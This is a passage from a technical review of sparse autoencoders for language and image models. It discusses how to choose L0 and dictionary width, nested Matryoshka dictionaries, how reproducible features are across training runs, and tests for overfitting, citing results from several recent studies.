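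These results undermine a standard way of comparing SAEs, which is to plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the method with the lowest curve. In the toy model, the trained SAEs had lower error than the true dictionary whenever L0 was below 11, so a training method that recovered the true features would look worse than one that mixed them. The plot is misleading only below the true L0, but nobody knows the true L0 for a language model.

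Whether L0 starts too high or too low during training also affects what the SAE learns. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started at an L0 of 20 and gradually lowered it to 11, the SAE still learned the correct features. When they started at 2 and raised it to 11, many atoms stayed wrong.

The right L0 also depends on the width. With 25 atoms for the same 50 features, an SAE can at best represent the 25 most common ones, of which 7.6 are present on average. SAEs with an L0 near 7.6 had the purest atoms, although these still contained pieces of the 25 omitted features because of hedging. Halving the width without lowering L0 can therefore also make L0 too high.

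### Estimating L0 from the atoms

If many atoms contain a piece of the same common feature, their directions become more similar. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore compute the average absolute cosine between all pairs of atoms, which they call c_dec. In the toy model, c_dec was lowest at an L0 of 11. For the 25-atom SAEs, it was lowest at an L0 near 7.6. When they packed the 50 features into 40 dimensions, it was still lowest at roughly the true L0.

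They then trained SAEs with 32,768 atoms on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. c_dec had a clear minimum for Llama but was almost flat over a wide range of L0 for layer 5 of Gemma. In both models, c_dec rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and classifiers that used only a few latents were most accurate near that value. Most published SAEs with a known L0 have fewer than 100 active latents, which is too few by this measure.

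The agreement with the classifiers is useful evidence because c_dec uses no labels. Choosing the minimum of the c_dec curve worked on the toy model, but on language models the best results came at the bend in the curve, which isn't always the minimum. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend c_dec mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low. A low c_dec also doesn't show that the atoms are right, since principal components are exactly perpendicular and have a c_dec of zero whether or not they match any features.

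A single L0 may not suit every latent. At an L0 of 750 on layer 12 of Gemma, some latents seemed purer than at 200, while others were more mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this L0 is too high for some latents and too low for others. Shi and colleagues report a related result from a synthetic benchmark with 16,384 known features, where one L0 gave the most accurate atoms and a different L0 gave the most accurate record of when each feature was present.

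### Why width has no evident stopping point

In early work on large SAEs, Gao and colleagues fitted the error as a power law in width plus a constant. Shi and colleagues quote a later fit for one layer of Gemma 2 9B, where the unexplained share of the variance is 0.186 + 2.708·m^(−0.317) for an SAE with m atoms. This gives 31% for 16,000 atoms and 22% for a million. The curve has no bend to suggest a width at which the SAE might have found all the features, and the limit of 18.6% is an extrapolation beyond the widths tested.

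Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2, doubling the width each time from 768 to 98,304. The squared error fell with every doubling, by 18% at the first and 6% at the last.

A penalty for width could still produce a stopping point. We can estimate the description length of these SAEs by assuming 7 bits per latent value and a Gaussian residual with equal variance in every coordinate. The SAE with 49,152 atoms then has the shortest description, using 21 fewer bits per token than the SAE with half as many atoms and 45 fewer than the one with twice as many. However, most of the 45-bit difference arises because L0 happens to rise from 42.4 to 43.9. A slightly different sparsity penalty could have changed that, so the minimum is too fragile to count as an estimate of the number of features.

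The smooth decline in error also doesn't show that the new atoms represent new features. Michaud and colleagues treat an SAE as a fixed supply of m atoms to distribute among features. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)) and each feature needs exactly one atom, the atoms go to the m most common features and the loss falls as m^(−α).

Now suppose each feature is a manifold, on which the loss falls as n^(−β) when n atoms are assigned to it. The best allocation makes the benefit of one more atom equal for all features, so n is proportional to i^(−(1+α)/(1+β)). If β is smaller than α, this falls so quickly that the most common features take up a fixed share of the atoms. The number of features with at least one atom then grows only as m^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, ten times as many atoms cover about seven times as many features. The loss still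 follows a power law, now with exponent β, so you can't tell which case applies from the shape of the curve.

In one simulation only the most common feature was a manifold, yet an SAE with 100 million atoms found just 3 million features. Michaud and colleagues don't claim that this happens in real SAEs, because nobody knows α or β for a language model. When the points in their toy data also varied in distance from the origin, adding atoms soon stopped reducing the loss. There is some evidence of the problem in practice. According to Shi and colleagues, Bhalla and colleagues tested five kinds of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B and found that the number of atoms useful for reconstructing a manifold was far larger than its dimension.

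### New features and broken-up old ones

If SAEs found a network's basic units, a wide enough dictionary would be unique and complete, and none of its atoms would break down into simpler ones. Leask and colleagues call such units canonical, and they tested whether SAE dictionaries are complete and whether their atoms break down.

Widening an SAE's dictionary both adds features and reworks old ones. One experiment tested whether a narrow SAE was complete by inserting latents from a wider one. Adding a latent usually reduced the error if its atom had a cosine below 0.7 with every atom in the narrow SAE, so it carried information that the narrow SAE lacked. Adding a latent with a more similar atom usually increased the error, because the SAE then represented the same thing twice, but the latent could replace its counterpart. When the width doubled from 768 to 1,536, 657 of the 1,536 latents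 were new by this rule, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

Some of the reworked atoms resembled several old atoms at once, which suggested that they were combinations, as in the blue square example. To test this, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the atoms of the first. This meta-SAE had 2,304 atoms and used about four of them to describe each of the 49,152 atoms of a GPT-2 SAE. It split an atom for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words that start with E, among others. Given descriptions of an atom's parts, a language model picked the right atom out of five 73% of the time. The meta-SAE's atoms also resembled those of ordinary SAEs of similar width to it.

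The evidence against completeness is stronger than the evidence that the atoms are divisible. The meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance of the atoms, so the parts listed for "Einstein" don't fully account for it. Shi and colleagues add that the test decomposes the atoms without examining activations or intervening on the network. It therefore can't show whether the network uses "Einstein" as one unit or as several. The count of new latents also depends on the 0.7 threshold, because the similarities fall along a continuous range.

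Failing to find canonical units with these SAEs doesn't prove that none exist. Chen and colleagues' definition of identifiable features allows wider dictionaries to split those features, but it applies only to dictionaries that explain the activations exactly, which no SAE has done at any width.

### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, try to cover several widths at once. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, choose a series of widths m₁ < m₂ < … < mₙ and minimize the sum of the errors

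‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²,

where x̂ᵢ uses only the first mᵢ atoms. The early atoms have to reconstruct activations without help from the later ones, so they tend to learn general features. This also discourages absorption. If an early "animal" latent were inactive for birds because a later latent covered them, the error of the smaller dictionaries would rise.

A Matryoshka SAE trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents in five nested levels and an L0 of 40, had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. It needed an average of one latent for each first letter, while the BatchTopK SAE needed three. The Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for the BatchTopK SAE, and took about 50% longer to train. As Bussmann and colleagues increased the width from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, the Matryoshka SAE improved or held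 steady on almost all measures, while other designs often got worse.

This is good evidence that nesting reduces the harm from a dictionary that is too wide. But the inner levels are narrow SAEs, so they are prone to hedging, and Chanin and colleagues argue that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption at the expense of more hedging. Hedging adds some "bird" to the "animal" latent's encoder weights and absorption subtracts it, so the two can cancel out. In a toy model with one general feature and three specific ones, giving the inner level a weight of 0.25 in the loss recovered the features almost perfectly. No single weight can balance every pair of features, but on Gemma, giving each level 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one gave better results than either a standard Matryoshka SAE or an ordinary SAE on several measures, though not all.

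Later work also weakens some of the evidence for nesting. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 audit of two of the tests on which Matryoshka SAEs had done especially well. These tests remove selected latents and measure the effect on classifiers. One of them ranked an SAE built from the true features, with exact latents, below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. The audit didn't cover the absorption measure, and another measure that passed the audit still favoured Matryoshka SAEs. In a separate synthetic test with features in random directions, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of the features and Matryoshka SAEs recovered 0.03%. Matryoshka SAEs are designed to find hierarchy, which those features lacked, but the test shows how badly they can do without it.

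With nesting, the analyst still has to choose the largest width, the sizes of the inner levels and L0. Nesting also doesn't guarantee the same features at different sparsity levels (*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025). An alternative is to train one ordinary SAE and cut it down to the size needed, but Peter and Søgaard found that the importance of atoms in an ordinary SAE follows a power law, which has no natural cutoff (*Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025).

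### Setting L0 automatically

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried adjusting L0 during training instead of comparing many finished SAEs. Every 100 steps, their procedure changes L0 slightly, estimates whether c_dec rose or fell, and moves L0 in the direction that lowers c_dec. L0 starts too high, because an SAE may not recover from a value that is too low, and a small downward bias keeps L0 moving where c_dec is flat. The procedure worked very well on toy models. On language models it required a lot of tuning, because c_dec is noisy, responds slowly to changes in L0 and is nearly flat around the best value. Instead of choosing one L0, the analyst has to choose a starting point, a learning rate, a bias and limits on the step size.

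The existing JumpReLU SAE design may partly solve the problem of choosing L0. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent and set the latent to zero below it. In the 50-feature toy model, a wide range of sparsity penalties all led to an L0 near 11, so the analyst didn't need to know the right L0 in advance. On layer 12 of Gemma, JumpReLU SAEs also did much better than BatchTopK SAEs when L0 was high, perhaps because each latent can have its own threshold.

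Another method, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute to Lee and colleagues (2025), chooses the number of active latents separately for each activation. It assumes the features are nearly perpendicular and adds latents until the length of the code is close to that of the activation. A setting in its loss may still affect L0, and it seems to produce far more active latents than most researchers consider practical. All these methods take the width as given, so an error in the width carries over to the L0 they select, as it did with 25 atoms for 50 features.

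## Whether repeated training runs find the same features

Training an SAE starts from random weights, so we can test how much its atoms depend on chance by training it again with a different random seed. If the data and training method determine the dictionary, both runs should return the same atoms in a different order. In published experiments, the share of atoms that recur ranges from under 2% to more than 90%, partly because the SAEs differ and partly because researchers define a match differently.

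### Matching the atoms of two runs

Since the order of the atoms is arbitrary, researchers first pair them up across runs, usually with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. They then count the pairs whose cosine exceeds a threshold, most often 0.7 (an angle of 46°). This threshold is far above chance in high dimensions. Among 32,768 random atoms in 768 dimensions, the best match for a random direction has a cosine of only about 0.15.

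A simpler method, nearest-neighbour matching, pairs each atom with the most similar atom in the other run, even if that atom is already paired. Suppose atoms a₁ and a₂ from one run have cosines of 0.95 and 0.80 with b₁ from the other run, and at most 0.2 with b₂. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both with b₁ and counts both as shared. One-to-one matching has to pair one of them with b₂, so it counts only the other as shared. However, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that both methods counted essentially the same fraction of atoms as shared.

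The share of features that recur across runs depends heavily on whether the encoder weights must match as well as the atoms. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, applied both standards to three SAEs for images of handwritten digits. For 48% of atoms, the nearest atom in another run had a cosine similarity above 0.7. Only 1.7% passed the stricter test, which pairs features one-to-one between runs, once by encoder weights and once by atoms, and requires both pairings to give the same partner with a cosine similarity above 0.7.

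The number of runs also affects the result. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2. On average, an atom from one run had a match in 75% of the other runs, but only 52% of atoms had a match in nearly all of them. Raising the threshold lowered the share of stable atoms for every type of SAE they tested, but the types kept roughly the same ranking.

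### Why published figures differ

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 atoms on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order. By the stricter test, the two runs shared 42% of their atoms. For an SAE with 131,072 atoms on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, and about 35% of the atoms in a typical run had no match in any of the other eight. This unmatched share seemed to level off above zero as they added runs, which suggests that further runs would keep producing new atoms.

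The overlap fell when they increased the width or k, and rose with longer training. Peng and colleagues also found less agreement at larger widths. In SAEs for Google's Gemini, 91.8% of atoms had a match in a second run at a width of 512, 87.0% at 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768, although k also doubled from 32 to 64 at the largest width. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of the activations, but not a universal list of the features a model uses.

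Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic, arguing in *Position* that high agreement between runs is achievable and that researchers should routinely measure it. Their TopK SAEs had agreement scores of 0.82 on Pythia-160M with 16,384 atoms and 0.79 on Gemma-2-2B with 65,536.

These scores are closer to Paulo and Belrose's than they look. Song and colleagues report the mean cosine over all matched pairs, so a score of 0.82 doesn't mean that 82% of atoms are shared. Their breakdown for Pythia shows that 83% of pairs had a cosine above 0.58. From this and the mean, we can work out that between 54% and 83% exceeded 0.7. Song and colleagues also didn't require the encoder weights to agree, and their SAE for Pythia was half as wide as Paulo and Belrose's.

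They also tried six sparsity settings for each type of SAE and reported the one with the highest agreement. On Pythia this was k = 20, the smallest value they tested, which fits the finding that overlap falls as k rises. The score of 0.82 is therefore close to a best case, whereas the 42% comes from a single setting that Paulo and Belrose didn't choose for its stability.

Both groups found that common features are more stable than rare ones. In Song and colleagues' SAE for Pythia, the mean cosine was 0.51 for the rarest group of features and 0.96 for the most common. This may be one reason wide dictionaries agree less, since many of their additional atoms are rarely active.

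### Tests with known features

On synthetic data, Song and colleagues compared agreement between runs with recovery of the true features. When the SAE had a tenth as many atoms as there were features, both were low, with mean cosines of 0.60 between runs and 0.75 with the true features. When it had 160 atoms for 80 features, recovery was nearly perfect at 0.95, but agreement between runs was only 0.77. Several atoms can represent the same feature when there are more atoms than features, and the extra atoms differ from run to run. Two runs can therefore both recover all the true features and still differ in many of their atoms.

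Another experiment varied k from 2 to 16 in an SAE of the correct width, using data with 40 features, eight of them active at a time. Recovery was best at k = 8, fell steeply below that and declined more slowly above it. Song and colleagues therefore suggest choosing a slightly higher k when unsure of the true sparsity.

However, the activations in this test had only eight dimensions. Any eight linearly independent atoms can reproduce any such activation exactly, so a perfect fit at k = 8 is no evidence that the dictionary is the true one. The spark condition can't hold beyond k = 4. The peak at 8 could therefore be due to either the true sparsity or the number of dimensions. The scores also have a high baseline, since two random dictionaries of 40 atoms in eight dimensions would have a mean matched cosine of roughly 0.7. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toy model, with 50 perpendicular features,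 is better evidence that a wrong L0 produces wrong atoms.

Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect agreement. Suppose an encoder recovers every k-sparse code exactly from the activation that code produces. No two such codes can give the same activation, because the encoder returns only one code for each activation. The dictionary therefore satisfies the spark condition, and by Hillar and Sommer's theorem it is unique, given enough varied data. But O'Neill and colleagues proved that one-pass encoders generally can't recover every code, so the argument applies to an ideal SAE and doesn't explain why real ones agree as often as they do.

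### What the stable features do

Gerasimov and colleagues used 96 SAEs to estimate how often each feature reappears across runs. All were TopK SAEs with 16,384 atoms and k = 64, trained on a billion tokens. They called a feature stable if it had a match in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it had one in at most 5%. About 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable. Longer training reduced the unstable share at first, but the share levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens.

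Removing stable features did much more damage than removing unstable ones, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions of the next token. This was true even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one, because the unstable features were active less than half as often. Automatic explanations of the two groups also differed. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of explanations for unstable features and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable features and 32% for stable ones.

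The subspace spanned by one run's unstable atoms fitted the unstable atoms of other runs almost as well as those runs' own subspaces did, so the unstable atoms were not random directions. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the runs find the same region of the space but end up with different axes within it. They reproduced this effect with 100 synthetic features in 32 dimensions, placing 20 of the features in a single plane. Atoms for those 20 features reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while atoms for the other 80 reappeared in almost every run. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark condition fails for the 20 features.

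This explanation probably covers only some of the unstable features in GPT-2. The subspace of the unstable features has an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 out of 768. That is smaller than for the stable features (about 620) but still most of the space, so agreement between runs on it is much weaker than agreement on a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues say they have shown one possible mechanism, not the cause of every unstable feature.

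They also compared types of SAE on the same layer of GPT-2:

| Type | L0 | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

At similar sparsity, the ReLU SAE was far more stable than the TopK SAE but reconstructed activations less well. Paulo and Belrose had also found ReLU SAEs more stable. Song and colleagues found the opposite on Pythia, where their ReLU SAE scored 0.47 and their TopK SAE scored 0.82. Dead atoms may explain part of this disagreement. They are not expected to match between runs, so including them lowers the mean score. Song and colleagues' ReLU SAE had many dead atoms, while Gerasimov and colleagues trained with an additional loss that revives them.

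### Predicting stability from one run

Training many SAEs takes a lot of compute. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026), Lim, Dasari and colleagues asked whether one run is enough to tell which features will reappear in others. They trained SAEs with 8,192 atoms on Pythia-70M, using three seeds for each of three values of k, and called a feature stable if it had a match in both other runs. After a billion tokens, 64.2% of features were stable at k = 64, 55.7% at k = 128 and 3.4% at k = 256.

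At k = 256, 69% of the atoms were dead, but dead atoms explain only part of the collapse in stability, because just 16% of the live features were stable. Adjusting the threshold for each k didn't remove the gap either. A likely reason is that sparsity does little to favour one dictionary over another when 256 atoms are active in a 512-dimensional space.

A simple classifier predicted stability at k = 64 using six statistics from a single run, such as how often a feature is active and how much it improves the reconstruction. Its AUROC was 0.869, meaning it ranked a randomly chosen stable feature above a randomly chosen unstable one 86.9% of the time. Activation frequency alone gave an AUROC of 0.610. The test omitted features with a match in only one of the two other runs, and these features are presumably the hardest to classify.

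An atom's closeness to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary was the best single predictor of whether it would reappear, with an AUROC of 0.816. Atoms in crowded regions were more likely to reappear, although Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite. Because an atom in a crowded region might match another by chance, they checked whether matched features were active on the same tokens. They were, with a median correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.03 or less for the second-best match.

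A classifier fitted to Pythia-70M worked almost as well on two larger Pythia models. On GPT-2, it reached 0.772 when the statistics were rescaled to GPT-2's own range, compared with 0.823 for a classifier fitted to GPT-2 itself. Without rescaling, it did worse than chance. A classifier fitted to SAEs trained for 50 million tokens also did much worse on SAEs trained for a billion.

Within each of these three studies (Paulo and Belrose's, Gerasimov and colleagues', and Lim and colleagues'), all runs used the same data in the same order. Lim and colleagues note that this probably makes the runs easier to match, so runs with different data or a different order may match less closely.

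### Matched atoms with different effects

Two atoms can point in the same direction and still represent different things. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove that the similarity of two atoms puts no limit on the similarity of their latents, even if both SAEs reconstruct every activation exactly. For example, two atoms with a cosine of 1 might never be active together, because one is active only in news articles and the other only in fiction.

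*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested whether matched features from different training runs have the same effect on the network. Li removed one run's feature from an image model's activations, separately removed the matching feature found by another run, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

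Of the matched pairs, 12% passed for layer 6 of the image model DINOv2, 41% for another model, SigLIP, and 70% for layer 11 of DINOv2 with a narrower SAE. Among pairs with cosines above 0.7 for both the atoms and the encoder weights, the shares were 59%, 79% and 89%, in the same order. The usual threshold therefore overstates how many features are interchangeable. The SAEs for layer 6 had about 550 active latents, and all the SAEs were trained on only 4,000 images, so the shares could be higher for well-trained sparse SAEs.

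One-to-one matching might also miss features that one run splits into several. Suvorikova and colleagues allow for this with optimal transport, which distributes each latent's share of the total squared activation among similar latents in the other run. If the other run splits a latent into two that carry 70% and 30% of its squared activation, optimal transport can assign it to both in those proportions, whereas one-to-one matching leaves one of the two without a partner. But splitting explained few of the failures in Li's experiments. When he replaced the match with a weighted combination of features from the other run, the number of passes rose only from 304 to 345 out of 2,560 for layer 6 of DINOv2, and from 1,790 to 1,852 for layer 11.

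### The cost of making runs agree

Several methods make SAEs more reproducible, but most have drawbacks. Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on the SAE's squared weights. On Pythia-70M, the share of live features that passed the strict test rose from under 2% to about 35%. But about 90% of the features died, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 at k = 40, so the number of shared features rose much less, from at most about 330 to about 600. The surviving features steered the model's output successfully 13.0% of the time, up from 6.3%. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller effective width, but they didn't compare the result with an ordinary SAE of that size.

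*Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) extends the Matryoshka design to give the atoms a fixed order of importance. On Gemma-2-2B, with 4,096 atoms, this made the first thousand or so atoms more stable than in Matryoshka SAEs, but the dictionary as a whole was less stable and the reconstruction slightly worse.

Archetypal SAEs restrict each atom to a weighted average of data points. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) attributes their stability mainly to starting all runs from the same cluster centres. An ordinary TopK SAE with the same starting point was more stable than the archetypal one, and the restriction lowered the explained variance on Pythia-160M from 91% to 76%. Runs that share a starting point are not independent, so their agreement may show only that training didn't move them far from it.

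Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the atoms from several runs, removed duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting SAE. It was more stable than an ordinary SAE and explained nearly as much variance. This method takes more computation, because the analyst has to train several SAEs to obtain one. Solving for each input's code separately can also improve agreement between runs, as *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports for an image model, but it is slower than using a one-pass encoder.

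### Choosing the number of atoms by stability

Analysts of signals and biological data have used repeated runs to choose components since the early 2000s. ICASSO, a method for independent component analysis, runs the algorithm many times from different starting values or on resampled data, then clusters the resulting components. Reliable components form tight clusters, and the analyst can discard the rest. Nonnegative matrix factorization describes data as sums of nonnegative parts. To choose the number of parts, analysts repeat the fit for each candidate number and measure how consistently the runs group the same samples together. They often choose the largest number before this consistency drops.

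When applying the same approach to SAEs, an analyst can't simply select the most stable dictionary, because narrow dictionaries tend to be more stable. That rule would favor Peng and colleagues' SAE with 512 atoms over the one with 4,096, although 3,564 atoms recurred in the wider SAE and only 470 in the narrower one. The analyst could instead look for a sudden drop in stability, as in matrix factorization. Lim and colleagues' results show one between k = 128 and k = 256, but most atoms died at the same point, so the drop may reflect a failure of training as much as the sparsity of the activations.

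Song and colleagues recommend choosing k by agreement between runs, because reconstruction error keeps falling as k grows. On Gemma-2-2B, agreement was highest at k = 80 among the six values they tried, and lower on both sides. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found signs of mixed features in the same model when L0 was below about 200, well above 80. The two studies used different widths, but their criteria may well disagree. On Pythia, the best k was the lowest one tried, so the optimum could be lower still. Song and colleagues warn that high agreement with poor reconstruction can mean that k is too small and every run has missed the same features.

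Stability is more useful for judging individual features at a given width and L0. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. Hardly any features were stable across runs, yet automatic explanations of them could still score well, so measuring stability revealed a problem that the explanation scores did not. Adding ICASSO's resampling would make the test stricter by also showing which features depend on a particular sample of text.

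### Why agreement doesn't imply truth

Repeated runs measure how much the result varies, not whether it is biased. If all the runs agree, the training objective probably has one solution that is easy to reach from many starting points, but that solution may not contain the network's features. For example, every run can merge two features that always occur together into one atom. Principal components can also recur in every run, whether or not they match any features.

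Song and colleagues found that agreement between runs was a practical lower bound on recovery of the true features in their simulations. The bound failed when Wang and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs on synthetic data with 100 features in 80 dimensions. The runs had a mean cosine of 0.57 with each other but only 0.48 with the true atoms. Because the SAEs had the correct width, this gap implies that they shared some of their errors. With ordered atoms, the mean cosine was 0.66 between runs and 0.81 with the true atoms.

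One run may find a real feature that another misses. Nelson and colleagues call agreement a prerequisite for finding the true features, but this applies to the dictionary as a whole. For example, one atom in Paulo and Belrose's SAEs responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation predicted its activity with a score of 0.865 out of 1. The atom paired with it in the other run had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to short groups of characters inside longer words.

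## Overfitting, and tests of whether a candidate feature is real

Repeated runs can't expose an error they all share, so analysts also need to test a candidate feature against something outside the SAE. Researchers use the word overfitting for three different problems. An SAE may fit noise in a limited sample and then reconstruct new activations badly. It may fit structure that comes from the text or the method and would exist even if the network had learned nothing. Or an analyst may search thousands of latents for one that matches a label and find a match that is due to chance. New data from the same source can reveal fitted noise and chance matches, but not structure that comes from the text, because new text has the same structure.

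### Noise in a limited sample

The standard check for fitted noise is to train the SAE on some of the activations and compare its reconstruction error on those with its error on the rest. For large SAEs, the two errors are usually very close. If training uses each activation only once, the SAE reconstructs each batch before learning from it, so the training error is already an error on new data.

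The parameter count gives a rough estimate of the gap between training error and error on new data. Bricken and colleagues trained their widest SAE, which had about 134 million encoder and decoder weights, on eight billion activations. By the reasoning behind AIC, each parameter inflates the log-likelihood of the training data by about one unit, so all the weights together inflate it by about 0.017 units per activation. If the errors were Gaussian in 512 coordinates, the training error would understate the error on new data by less than 0.01%.

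Average held-out error reveals little about rare features. Suppose a feature occurs in one activation in a million, with a strength of 10σ, where σ is the noise in each of 4,096 coordinates. A sample of 100 million activations contains 100 examples. Even if someone identified all 100 and averaged them, the noise in the average would have a length of 6.4σ, so the estimated atom would have a cosine of only 0.84 with the true direction. With 10,000 examples, the cosine would be 0.998. Average held-out error would not reveal the problem, because leaving the feature out entirely adds just 0.0001σ² to a mean squared error of about 4,096σ². To judge a rare atom, an analyst has to measure the error on the activations where its latent is active.

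Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) show in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that SAEs can explain most of the variance in activations while missing most of the features behind them. They generated activations from 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and frequencies ranging from three in a million to 6%. They gave four types of SAE the correct width and L0. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered 7–9%. The recovered features were almost all among the most common. Too few examples of the rare features can't be the whole explanation, because the last three types did even worse when every feature was equally common.

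### Spikes from too few samples

When samples are scarce, independent component analysis (ICA) overfits by returning sources that are flat except for a single spike, even if the data are pure noise. Researchers who analyse brain recordings call this overlearning.

With too few samples, ICA can mistake noise for a source. It looks for directions in which the data are far from Gaussian, and one common measure is the average fourth power of the projections, which is 3 for a Gaussian with variance one. If we project N samples of Gaussian noise in d dimensions, with variance one in each coordinate, onto the direction of one sample, that sample's projection is its length, about √d, while the others are around 1 in size. The average fourth power is then about 3 + d²/N. With d = 100 and N = 1,000, this is 13, and the direction looks like an excellent source. With a million samples, it is 3.01. If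 there are no more samples than dimensions, there is usually a direction in which every projection but one is exactly zero.

The usual remedies are to collect more samples or to reduce the number of dimensions first. For activations with d = 4,096, d² is about 17 million, so a few million activations would be too few for this kind of ICA. Correlations between neighbouring tokens raise the requirement further. An SAE optimizes a different criterion, but it can overfit in a similar way by devoting an atom to one document that appears many times in its training data. Running the SAE on fresh text and counting how often each latent is active would expose such an atom.

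### Why held-out error doesn't settle the width

Held-out error is a poor guide to the number of components because the encoder receives as input the activation it has to reconstruct. In principal component analysis, for example, held-out error keeps falling as the number of components grows, because projecting a new activation onto an additional direction never increases the error, even if that direction fits only noise.

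Art Owen and Patrick Perry proposed a solution for factor models in 2009, called bi-cross-validation. It hides some coordinates as well as some activations, which divides the data into four blocks:

| | Hidden coordinates | Other coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| **Held-out activations** | X₁₁ | X₁₂ |
| **Other activations** | X₂₁ | X₂₂ |

The analyst approximates X₂₂ with q factors and predicts the hidden block by

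X̂₁₁ = X₁₂ (X₂₂)_q⁺ X₂₁,

where (X₂₂)_q⁺ is the pseudoinverse of that approximation, a generalized form of 1/X₂₂. If the data are the rows (1, 2) and (3, 6), which have exactly one factor, the prediction for the top left entry is 2 × (1/6) × 3 = 1, which is correct. With too few factors the prediction misses real structure, and with too many it also uses noise in X₂₂ that tells nothing about the hidden block. The analyst repeats this with different blocks and chooses the q with the lowest error. The method needs noise that is independent across coordinates, since the visible coordinates would help to predict correlated noise just as they help to predict a factor.

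None of these tests penalizes a duplicated atom much. If a dictionary contains the same atom twice and each copy carries half of the original latent, the reconstructions and the L1 penalty stay the same on both old and new data. In a TopK SAE, the copies can be active on different inputs, so that only one is active at a time. Two copies also predict the same values for held-out coordinates as one, so bi-cross-validation can't detect the duplicate. AIC does penalize the duplicate's extra parameters, but that penalty is tiny when there are billions of activations.

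Splitting a feature can lower the held-out error. The separate atoms for letters and digits in base64 text describe a real difference that new text will also contain. So we can't use good held-out reconstruction to determine whether the network represents one feature or three.

### A bound on the language model's error

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, use SAEs to study overfitting by the language model itself. They prove an upper bound on its average loss on new text from the same source. The bound starts from the loss measured on a test sample when SAE reconstructions replace the activations, and restricts the SAE to a pool of u latents. It then adds terms for the change in loss that the SAE causes and for activations that need latents outside the pool, plus a penalty that grows with the square root of u log(em/u) divided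 by the number of test sequences. (Here e is 2.718.)

With 70,000 test sequences, the bound for GPT-2 was 14.84 bits per token. The measured loss was 7.37 bits, and guessing uniformly among all tokens would give 15.62. For Gemma-2B, the bound was 13.60, the measured loss 6.43 and the loss from guessing 17.97. Both bounds are below the loss from guessing, whereas bounds based on a language model's parameter count usually aren't. But Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal concede that Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for a model fixed in advance, is tighter. With the same number of sequences, it would add less than 0.1 bits to GPT-2's measured loss.

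They value their bound because it relates the loss to the SAE's active latents. But the pool for GPT-2 included 24,399 of the 24,576 latents, so the penalty depends much more on the dictionary's size than on its sparsity. The proof also works for any dictionary chosen before the test, including a random one, so we can't use the bound on the language model's loss to determine whether any latent is a real feature.

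### Features of an untrained network

If the text or the method produces a feature, the same kind of feature should appear when the network has random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs with 64 atoms per dimension and k = 32 on the trained models and on three random versions of each. One was the model before training. In the other two, they replaced the trained weights with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance, but one of these kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input). As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, so no token had a consistent representation.

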